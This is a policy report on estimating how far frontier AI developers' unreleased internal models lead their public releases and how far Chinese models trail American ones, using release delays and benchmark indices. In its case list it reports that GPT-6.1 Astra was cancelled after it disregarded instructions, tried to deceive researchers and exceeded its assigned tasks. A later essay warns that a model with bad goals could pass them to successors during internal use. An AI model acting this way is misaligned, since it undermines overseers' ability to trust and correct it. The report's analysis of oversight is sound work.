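# Monitoring Frontier AI Models That Have Not Been Released

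## What an unreleased model is and who can see it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train these models in large data centres and usually use a new one for their own projects before anyone else gets it. A model is unreleased as long as the public cannot use it, even if the company has announced it. During that time, outsiders, including governments and competitors, have to estimate what the model can do because they cannot test it.

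Claude Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, is an unusually well-documented case. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and decided against selling it to the public. Accounts differ on whether its staff had been using it for about a month or at least six weeks by then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests and risks, says staff at large got the first early version on 24 February, just after a small group had tested it in a 24-hour safety review. The public learned of the model on 26 March, when Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that the company had left a draft announcement in a data store that anyone could search. "About a month" therefore fits the 30 days from the staff release to that report, and six weeks fits the 42 days from the staff release to the official announcement.

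The model also changed somewhat between February and April. Anthropic kept training it while staff used it. The company counts a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions, and it adjusted the training several times in response. A rumour or leaked test result may therefore be accurate but describe a version that the developer has since replaced.

### From the training run to open weights

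The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer runs thousands of chips for weeks or months while a network learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Outsiders can see little beyond buildings, chip purchases and power use. Website owners can also identify visits from ClaudeBot, the crawler Anthropic uses to collect pages, but they can't tell which model the pages are for or whether a training run is under way.

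Further training, called post-training, then turns the raw network into an assistant. Anthropic hires people through data-work platforms to choose between the model's answers, test its safety and attack it, so some contractors see fragments of its output. The developer saves snapshots during training and may also keep a "helpful-only" version, without safeguards, to measure how dangerous the model could be. Several versions therefore exist at once, and the most dangerous may never be released to customers.

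In internal deployment, a developer uses the model for its own work. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company used Mythos Preview widely in research and development, model training, security and building safeguards, often as an autonomous agent. Outsiders can't directly see this use. Some do get access to a model before it is announced. The research organisations METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release, as did government organisations. Everyone else depends on leaks, people who talk about the model and what the company publishes later.

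Restricted release gives access only to chosen outsiders. For Mythos Preview, these were mainly organisations that maintain important software, and they could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the launch partners, and many partners had already used the model "for several weeks" by 7 April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the initial group at roughly 50 and adds about 150 more organisations on 2 June. By 6 October, Anthropic had moved to three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply. Partners can watch the model work, while everyone else has to rely on published test scores, a price list and whatever the partners choose to report.

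The distinction between restricted and public release is unclear in practice. According to a forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, Anthropic's safety policy required it to publish a discussion of risks once it "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model, but did not define "publicly". The post argues that partners' early access probably counted, which would make the discussion Anthropic published on 7 April weeks late. Anyone comparing release dates across developers has the same problem and needs to know who had access on each date.

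Public release lets anyone test the version of the model on sale. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. A public test of Fable 5 in those fields therefore measures the safeguards as well as the model. The last possible stage, which many developers never reach, is to release the model's weights, or trained parameters. Anyone can then download the model, run it without supervision and remove its safeguards to test it without them, although the training data and methods may stay secret.

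Some AI companies have not released any model. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. According to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026), on 27 July 2026 the company was worth about $32 billion but had no product and had never given a public demonstration. Outsiders could observe its finances and hardware. SSI had used Google's chips, and a deal that Nvidia announced that day was to increase its training capacity tenfold. Nvidia agreed only after "rare access" to SSI's secret research, so at least one outsider had seen the work. On 26 August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported an investor's claim that a first model was days away, and rumors that a secret launch had already happened. SSI had still released nothing as of that date, so outside estimates have no public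 model to start from.

### Two definitions of internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead define an internally deployed model as one that does privileged tasks inside the developer, meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or infrastructure. These include AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems. They deliberately depart from the earlier definition because it excludes models that do safety-critical work inside the company and are also available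 outside it.

The two definitions give different results for Mythos Preview. Under Apollo's definition, its internal deployment ended when the first outside customer got access, some time before 26 March. Under the newer definition, it continued through April and beyond because Anthropic kept using the model for research and training, and even a full public release would not have ended it. Conversely, an unreleased model used only to draft its maker's sales letters would count as internally deployed under Apollo's definition but not under the newer one.

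Exclusivity is a good marker of the period when outsiders know least. The task-based definition follows the risk more closely, since a model that writes training code can affect its successors whether or not customers also have it. But that definition is hard to use for estimation, because you can't tell whether a model counts until you know what it is doing, which is often what you are trying to find out. The workable definition is broader than either and covers any use of a model by its own developer's staff and systems, whoever else has access.

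### Who can see what

The four observers below differ in what they can collect and what a developer chooses to show them. The table describes their typical access when the developer is in the US.

| Observer | Training and internal deployment | Restricted release | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own government | What the developer volunteers or the law requires; sometimes early tests | Briefings, and direct tests where the developer agrees | Its own tests, perhaps including versions without safeguards |
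| A rival company | Rumour, staff who change jobs, shared suppliers and investors | Hands-on use if it is a partner, within the terms; otherwise published scores | Full testing of the version on sale |
| A rival state | Satellite images, intelligence work, possibly theft | Published documents; partners' systems as a further target for spying | Testing of the version on sale, directly or through intermediaries |
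| The public | Leaks and hints | System card, prices, partners' reports | Its own tests of the version on sale |

The order of the rows is a poor guide to who knows most. Google and Microsoft develop AI models of their own, and as launch partners they could use Mythos Preview while the public could only read about it. A government without an agreement or a reporting law may know less about a company down the road than that company's cloud provider does. (SSI trained its systems on infrastructure belonging to Google, which is also a competitor and whose parent company is an investor.)

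### Why developers wait, and why others want to know

Anthropic gave cybersecurity as its main reason for holding Mythos Preview back. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and attackers could use the same skill. Anthropic said its safety policy did not require the decision. Cost is a less flattering explanation. Nolan reports that the leaked draft also described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Outsiders can't easily separate the two motives, because either worry about hackers or a shortage of chips would lead a company to start with a small group of customers.

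A developer may also prefer to keep its best model for itself. Stix and colleagues expect companies to cut back outside access for competitive gain, especially once models can do the work of AI researchers, the scarcest labour these companies have. The leading company could then use its unreleased model to extend its lead. It is hard to judge how strong this incentive is today. Technical staff surveyed by Anthropic estimated an average productivity gain of around fourfold from Mythos Preview, but the company estimates that overall progress sped up by less than a factor of two, because testing promising ideas still takes computing power. Developers also have a reason to release their models, since a model that nobody can buy brings in no revenue.

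People outside the company who defend computer systems want time to prepare. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic's Logan Graham estimated that other companies would release models with similar powers in six to 18 months. A bank or hospital that knows this can speed up its repairs. One flaw that Mythos Preview found, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had been there for 27 years. Charnock and colleagues also list theft among the risks of internally deployed models. To judge whether a company's security is good enough, a government needs some idea of what could be stolen.

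Officials and executives who argue about the pace of development also act on beliefs about the leader's position, and those beliefs are out of date if they are based only on public models. But better information might not slow anyone down. Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a large shift of computing power towards internal use could push competitors to accelerate. States that bargain over limits on AI face a harder problem, because each would have to give something up in exchange for restraint it cannot observe, from a counterpart with reasons to hide or exaggerate what it has.

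### The units

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model, combining results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. It uses item response theory, a method also used in educational testing, to give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. A model's expected result on a benchmark rises with C − D along an S-shaped curve and reaches 50% where the two are equal. Epoch can therefore score a model without results from every benchmark. If few benchmarks are hard enough for the best model, its score becomes imprecise, a problem Anthropic reports for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also computes its own version, the AECI, from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. ECI and AECI scores are not comparable, so plotting them on one chart is a mistake, though an easy one to make.

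Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a chip that works twice as fast counts as two. This unit makes it possible to add up the computing power of different chips, such as the Google chips SSI started on and those in the Nvidia systems it moved to.

The two are connected by time. One H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100e for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% of their theoretical speed. The training compute is then 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP. This figure measures effort, and the ECI of the resulting model does not follow directly from it because developers learn to get more capability from the same compute.

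### What an estimate has to answer

Monitoring starts with establishing whether a model better than the public ones exists. The Mythos Preview leak confirmed in an evening that one did. As of late August 2026, nobody outside a small group could say whether SSI had one.

Outsiders need different evidence to judge how capable the model is. The leaked draft claimed "dramatically higher scores" than Anthropic's best public model in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, but gave little idea of how much higher. Anthropic itself provided detailed results on 7 April.

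Anthropic has outlined who uses the model and for what by naming the areas of work. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose much more: what share of the computing power for running models internally goes to internally deployed ones, how long those models work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.

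## Estimating how far a company's internal models are ahead of its releases

A company's hidden lead depends on how long it keeps a model to itself and how fast its models are improving. Outsiders can't observe either directly, but they can look up how long past models stayed inside their developers and how quickly public benchmark scores have risen. Multiplying the two gives a first estimate. The procedure has five steps:

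1. Choose the event that starts the clock: the end of pretraining, first internal use or the announcement.
2. Collect past cases and note which event each date refers to.
3. Take the range of delays. Keep models that are still unreleased in the list, marked "at least".
4. Multiply the delay by the recent rate of progress to convert months into capability.
5. Adjust for whatever is unusual about the company now, such as a pause in training.

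The release delay is the time between a model's first use inside its developer and its public release. Developers seldom publish the date of first internal use, so many estimates of the delay start from a different date.

### Where to start the clock

For Mythos Preview, the estimated delay before public release depends heavily on the starting date. Its public successor, Claude Fable 5, is the safeguarded form of Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as an update of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI dates Fable 5's release to 9 June 2026, which is 105 days after Mythos Preview's first internal use on 24 February, 75 days after the leak on 26 March, and 63 days after the official announcement on 7 April. The delay would be longer still if counted from the end of pretraining.

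The choice of starting date matters even more for GPT-4. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders put the end of its pretraining about seven months before its release. OpenAI announced and released GPT-4 on the same day, so counting from the announcement gives a delay of zero.

Counting from the end of pretraining overstates how long a usable model existed before release, because the raw network still needs weeks of work. According to *Under the Radar*, a policy paper from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative American think tank, this work includes training the model to refuse harmful requests, building infrastructure that makes it cheaper to run and improving it at important tasks. If the count starts at the announcement instead, the estimated delay is too short, because the developer already had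 the model by then.

The date of first internal use is the best one to use where a developer gives it, and system cards are the place to look. Anthropic gave this date for Mythos Preview in that model's card, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment. The date still needs some care, because the version staff first used may have been weaker than the one partners got.

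A model can also do important work before its training ends. In September 2026, OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems in mathematics "in less than a month of training", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. If the model was still in training then, an estimate that counts time only from the end of training would miss those results.

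The end of the period also needs a definition. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 17 December. Epoch AI gives the preview an ECI of 135.8 and the full version 142.7. Counting the preview as the release of o1 makes the delay three months shorter, but the preview was clearly a weaker model.

### Seven cases

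The release dates for GPT-4, o1, o3 and Fable 5 in the table below come from Epoch AI. The starting dates vary in quality. Buck and Anders give second-hand dates for GPT-4 and o1. They count o1 from November 2023, when an OpenAI project known as Q* already existed, so their ten-month figure measures the age of a research project. A model recognisable as o1 may have existed for much less time. For o3, o1's successor, the America First Policy Institute counts from the announcement.

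AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In late August 2025, the model's release was still months away. It is unclear which later product, if any, contained it.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company dropped the plan because the model disregarded instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI launched its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

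The last case is the model OpenAI used to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI disclosed the model on 8 September 2026 in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Four weeks later, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it announced a much larger set of results from the same model, in 722 manuscripts.

| Model | Clock starts | Public release | Delay | Source of starting date |
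|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, about August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | Buck and Anders |
| o1 | Q* project, November 2023 | 12 September 2024 (preview) | About 10 months | Buck and Anders |
| o3 | Announcement, December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | About 4 months | America First Policy Institute |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Result, July 2025 | Unclear | At least 1 month | AI Frontiers |
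| Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Never; Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 | 3.5 months to Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Reports of cancellation, 29 September 2026 | Never; GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 | At least 7 weeks to GPT-6.2 Astra | Gangwar |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Disclosure, 8 September 2026 | None by 6 October 2026 | At least 4 weeks | OpenAI |

Only GPT-4, o1 and o3 have both a start date and a release date, and the start date marks a different event for each, so averaging the three gaps would be a mistake. Leaving out models that were never released, or had not yet been released, would also be a mistake. The models a company holds longest are the most likely to lack a release date, so the estimated gap would be too short without them.

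Estimates based on well-known models are also biased in the other direction, toward overstating the lead. People remember GPT-4 and Mythos Preview because they were remarkable, but write little about the many ordinary updates that may have reached customers within weeks.

Traces of a model that outsiders find before its release usually give only a minimum for how long the company has had it. *OpenAI GPT 6.2 Astra疑似灰测* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that some customers of OpenAI's coding tool Codex found the name "gpt-6.2-astra" in their usage statistics. The traces began on 31 October, 17 days before the model's release. The name turned out to be right, but OpenAI's staff presumably had the model for longer than 17 days before the release.

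The interval in the table with the most reliable dates is the three and a half months from Mythos Preview's first internal use to the release of Fable 5. GPT-4's seven months are a reasonable upper limit for a current American developer, because they are counted from a point when the model could not yet be used as a product. The start date for o1's ten months is too uncertain to justify raising that limit.

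### Two overall estimates

The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the undisclosed models of top AI companies were "about two months ahead of the public frontier". The institute wants the government to learn about such models sooner, which gives it a reason to make the lead look large, so this modest figure is a little more believable than it would be from a company defending its secrecy. But the institute doesn't explain where the figure comes from, and the one dated example in its paper, o3, had a delay twice as long.

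Buck Shlegeris, the "Buck" of the Redwood essay, got his estimate of 2.5 months from a thought experiment. He compared taking a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, where he could see what employees see, with having a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise know n months from now. He then asked what value of n would make the two equally useful to someone trying to make AI go well. His answer was close to the median view of the company staff he had asked, and he says he isn't very sure of it.

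The 2.5-month figure covers much more than capabilities. Shlegeris thinks the most important inside knowledge is how companies train their models to behave well, what problems come up, and how much one can trust the people in charge. He ranks knowledge of new models' abilities second, and thinks employees now get little head start there because companies release models fairly soon after training and testing them. If he is right, the lead in capability alone could be shorter.

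Other features of the thought experiment lower the number. Shlegeris already talks to researchers at these companies and hears rumours, so a civil servant without those contacts would learn more from the job than he would. An employee also sees only some of one company's secrets. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the knowledge gap between an outside researcher like him and the chief executive.

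The two estimates agree closely, but this is weak evidence that they are right. They measure different things, and the institute gives no method, so it may have relied on the same circle of people Shlegeris consulted. I would treat the two as one informed opinion that the typical lead in 2026 was a couple of months.

### From months to capability

Epoch AI finds that the best public ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 1.17 points a month. Multiplying this rate by the release delay gives the lead in points. A delay of two months gives a lead of 2.3 points, Shlegeris's 2.5 months gives 2.9, the three and a half months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 gives about 4, and seven months gives about 8.

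Epoch AI scores GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, 2.3 points above GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, so a two-month lead is about the size of one routine upgrade. GPT-5.4 Pro is about 8 points above GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025. A seven-month lead would put a company's staff several upgrades ahead of its customers.

To estimate the internal model's level, an analyst has to extend the public trend to the present before adding the lead. On 2 August 2026 the highest score in Epoch AI's table was Fable 5's 162.5, but that model was 54 days old, and at 14 points a year the trend had risen 2.1 points since its release. Adding those 2.1 points and another 2.3 for a two-month delay gives about 167. Using 8.2 points for a seven-month delay instead of the 2.3 gives about 173. In effect, the analyst assumes that the model inside the company today is the one the public will get in two or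 seven months.

The result is less precise than it looks. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the uncertainty is larger than a two-month lead, even for a model that anyone can test. Progress is also uneven. GPT-5.4 Pro was released only four weeks after GPT-5.3 Codex, but the improvement equaled two months of progress on the trend line.

Converting a past release delay into a capability gap requires the rate of progress at the time. Epoch AI estimates that models without o1-style reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so GPT-4's seven-month delay was worth about 3.5 points. The same delay today would mean a gap more than twice as large.

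A single index is also a poor measure of a model that is far ahead in one field. On 3 November 2026, OpenAI published an engineering-design score of 0.875 for an unreleased model, compared with 0.594 for GPT-6 Astra, according to 凤凰网. Converting that difference into months requires knowing how fast scores on the same test had been rising.

The mathematics model's lead over released models is even harder to estimate. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), an automated summary of a newsletter, reports that OpenAI called the model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra and used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes proof. Some of the achievement may therefore reflect the amount of computing power used. The later results took much less, averaging the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use each. But in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted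 hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating claims that one agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model.

### If internal models speed up research

The conversion is accurate only if progress inside the company is as fast as the public trend. Public models reflect research from months earlier, so if an internal model has since begun to speed up research, the public trend won't show it yet. Suppose a company's rate of progress doubled smoothly over the past seven months, from 14 to 28 points a year. Its lead would then be nearly 12 points, but the standard calculation would still give 8. The error would become visible only when the company released the models it had developed at the faster rate.

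The delay may grow at the same time. If a company is confident of its lead because its models are accelerating its research, Buck and Anders expect it to feel less pressure to release them. Both numbers in the multiplication would then be too low. They also warn that two months of information could matter far more during rapid progress than it does now.

Evidence from the first half of 2026 suggests a modest effect. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites outside estimates that put the model on the existing ECI trend, although Anthropic's internal version of the index makes this less clear. Todd concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. For a cautious upper figure, an analyst can double the rate,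 which turns a two-month lead into 4.7 points and a seven-month lead into about 16.

### Is the delay shrinking or growing?

Competition is the main reason to expect shorter delays. Buck and Anders argue that OpenAI's lead has shrunk so much since ChatGPT that it probably can't risk holding back a leading model for seven months again. OpenAI's recent pace of releases is consistent with this, as it set a new high on Epoch AI's index four times between December 2025 and April 2026, never more than eight weeks apart.

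However, frequent releases don't prove that delays are short. A company could release a model every month and still hold each one for six months before release. If OpenAI staff had used GPT-5.5 Pro for just two months before its release on 23 April, they would have had it before the company released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. The mathematics model is a real example, since OpenAI disclosed it within days of launching GPT-6 Astra.

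Like Stix and colleagues, AI Frontiers expects companies to withhold models that can do research, which would lengthen the delay before release. Google's engineers, for example, already had an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data. The 2026 cases give this argument limited support. OpenAI published the mathematics model's results without releasing the model, but its motive is unclear. But it sold GPT-6.2 Astra to the public even though, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), this was its first public model rated "high" for the ability to speed up AI development.

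The America First Policy Institute thinks restricted release is probably widening the gap, because it adds a stage between internal and public use. Mythos Preview's partners, for example, had access at least two months before Fable 5 came out. But later in the year the extra stage nearly disappeared. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised paying customers access within days of the first organisations, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the public and restricted forms of one model together on 9 November.

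Only capability in particular fields remains restricted. Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% on a test of scientific research and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, so the public gets almost all of the capability in that field. In cybersecurity and biology, where Fable's safeguards apply, a customer without approval may never get the model's full ability. An analyst should therefore estimate a separate delay for these two fields.

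Safety holds and government orders have clearly lengthened some delays. OpenAI's customers waited seven weeks for a replacement after GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled. In June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release, and Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone until the government lifted the controls 18 days later. None of the 2026 cases has yet matched GPT-4's seven-month delay. The evidence doesn't establish a trend in either direction, because there are so few cases and the longest delays are necessarily still hidden. For late 2026, a sensible central range for internal models' lead over releases is two to four months, or roughly 2 to 5 ECI points at the public rate of progress.

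Delaying a release can also widen the lead. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, describes a company that withholds a finished model from the public for safety reasons while its staff use it to build a better one. By the time the public gets the first model, the company has moved on to the second. The essay argues that the decisive risks arise during this internal work, because a model with bad goals could pass them on to its successors while outsiders know too little to react. It recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

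The essay leans towards public release despite the arguments against it, with the caveat that these policies are hard to judge. Holding back a dangerous model gives defenders time and probably reduces misuse in the short term. Public release also lets rivals use the model for their own research or train on its outputs, which speeds up the whole field. The essay describes this as plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing.

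A release delay counts in full toward the estimate only if work inside the company continued during it. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, seven weeks of normal progress would have added about 1.9 points to the lead of its internal models over its releases. But Bloomberg reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems for part of the autumn and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, so the actual increase was probably smaller. Anthropic kept using Mythos Preview for research and model training while its public release was delayed, so the full delay counts in that case.

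## Estimating a foreign developer's capabilities from what it releases

A government usually does not know when a foreign developer first used a model internally. It can, however, test the developer's public models and estimate how many months ago the leading country's public models were equally good. That number of months is the measured gap.

An analyst computes the gap by taking the follower's newest model, finding the leader's first model that scored at least as high on the same test, and counting the months between the two releases. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6 in Epoch AI's table of May 2026. The first American model in the table to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, so the measured gap was five months.

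A small scoring error can substantially change the gap estimated from a single comparison like this, because the leader's best score rises in steps. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, the match would have been GPT-5, from August 2025, and the gap would have been more than eight months. Kimi K2.6's confidence interval is 148.4 to 159.3, so a two-point error is quite possible. Some of the error probably affects both models alike and cancels out (nearly all recent models in the table have intervals of a similar shape), but averaging over several releases is still safer.

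The measured gap also describes only past progress. A five-month gap means that China's best public model in April 2026 was about as good as America's best from the previous November. China may take more or less than five months to match the American models of April.

### What testers found in 2026

Most of the published figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls. Epoch AI compared the two groups on its general index in May 2026. In October it compared them on a separate cybersecurity index, and its *Open-weight models* lists the result.

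Two government bodies ran their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skill in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), part of the standards institute NIST, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released on 16 June. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives NIST's later estimate for GLM-5.3.

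| Tester | What it measured | Follower | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All fields | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
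| NIST, in The Straits Times | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI also gives its general gap as 8 ECI points, which doesn't match its figure in months well. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points takes almost seven months, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the pair Epoch AI uses to illustrate the difference, came out eight and a half months apart. The month figure measures how long ago closed models were at the level open models have reached now, while the point figure compares the best models of both kinds at the same time, so the two agree only if progress has been steady. An analyst who wants to know how much better the leader's models are should use the points and not convert the months.

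AISI's short tasks test particular skills, such as finding a flaw in a program or taking compiled software apart to see how it works. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which range from work a technical non-expert could do to work that requires ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February.

AISI's other test is a 32-step attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and because a model that stalls may lack either a hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.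 But the longer gap on the network test is more relevant to a government worried about autonomous attacks.

The tests also don't account for price. A full attempt at a network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker on a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with the weaker DeepSeek model, which narrows the practical gap.

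*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the two governments, shows how quickly the follower can move. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, one month after GLM-5.2 came out. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a test of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, however, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. The testers did not estimate the gap in months, and they based their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 on the Chrome test alone.

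Estimates for GLM-5.3 differ most. NIST's is four months and Epoch AI's is six to seven, based on different sets of tasks, and neither is obviously better. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios. Four to seven months is therefore a fair range for cyber capability in the second half of 2026.

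It is unclear whether the gap is growing. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so on its tests the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's general figure, however, rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

### Open against closed, and China against the United States

In 2026 the gap between open and closed models was a good proxy for the gap between China and the US, because the best open models were Chinese and the best closed models were American. In Epoch AI's May table, the open model Kimi K2.6 scores higher than every closed Chinese model. The closest is Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, at 150.2.

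But open models and Chinese models trail the frontier by similar amounts because of what companies have chosen to release. Before Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, an American company made the best open models, and Chinese models were further behind the frontier than open models were. The two lags could diverge again. If an American company released the weights of its best model, open models would catch up with closed ones, but Chinese models would be as far behind as before. If Chinese companies started to sell their best models only as a service, open models would fall behind even if Chinese research had not slowed down.

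The best procedure is to sort models by the developer's country and include closed models. Recording two dates for each model also helps, since a company may offer a model as a service before it publishes the weights. Moonshot planned to leave 11 days between the two for Kimi K3. The service date is the right one for judging Moonshot's capabilities, while the date the weights are published matters to anyone worried about hackers removing the safeguards.

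A national gap also describes only the best company in each country. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind than GLM-5.2 in AISI's tests, so an analyst assessing DeepSeek should use DeepSeek's own models.

### Correcting for models that neither side has released

The measured capability gap compares only public models. Tech Jack Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* attributes to Epoch AI the caveat that closed developers' unreleased models make the true gap larger than the measured one. Chinese developers may also be holding back better models, which would make the true gap smaller.

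The full correction follows from four quantities. Suppose the leader first has a certain capability inside its laboratories at time *L* and releases it after a delay *a*. The follower first has the same capability at time *F* and releases it after a delay *b*. Outsiders see only the releases, so

measured gap = (*F* + *b*) − (*L* + *a*).

The true gap is *F* − *L*. Rearranging gives

**true gap = measured gap + own release delay − rival's release delay.**

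"Own" here means the leader's, from the point of view of an American official estimating China's capabilities. The leader's delay adds to its lead in full because a model held in an American laboratory for two months existed for those two months before its release. The follower's delay reduces the lead because its model also existed before release.

We use a measured gap of 4 to 7 months, which covers most of the figures above, and an American delay of two months, the lower end of the central range for late 2026. Nobody knows the Chinese delay, so we use a range of zero to six months.

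| Measured gap | Rival releases at once | Rival waits 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 + 2 − 0 = 6 months | 4 + 2 − 6 = 0 months |
| 7 months | 7 + 2 − 0 = 9 months | 7 + 2 − 6 = 3 months |

The true gap could therefore be anywhere from zero to nine months. If American companies wait four months instead of two, every estimate rises by two months. Most of the uncertainty in this range comes from the rival's delay, so a better estimate of that delay would be more useful than another round of benchmarks.

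Z.ai's releases give some evidence of how long a developer holds a finished model before releasing it. Z.ai states in the *GLM-5.3* model card that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. If it began the extra training only after releasing GLM-5.2, it held the finished model for less than two months, though it may have begun earlier. A delay of zero to two months gives a true gap of four to nine months, which is a reasonable estimate if Z.ai is typical and has no better model in reserve. The six-month delay applies to a developer that is deliberately hiding something.

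Claude Mythos Preview allows a rough check with real dates. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic reported in September that GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos on that test, 4.2 months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos for six weeks before its announcement, so the gap was 5.6 months, minus however long Z.ai had GLM-5.3 before announcing it. This is only one test, and Anthropic has some interest in drawing attention to dangerous open models because it sells closed ones.

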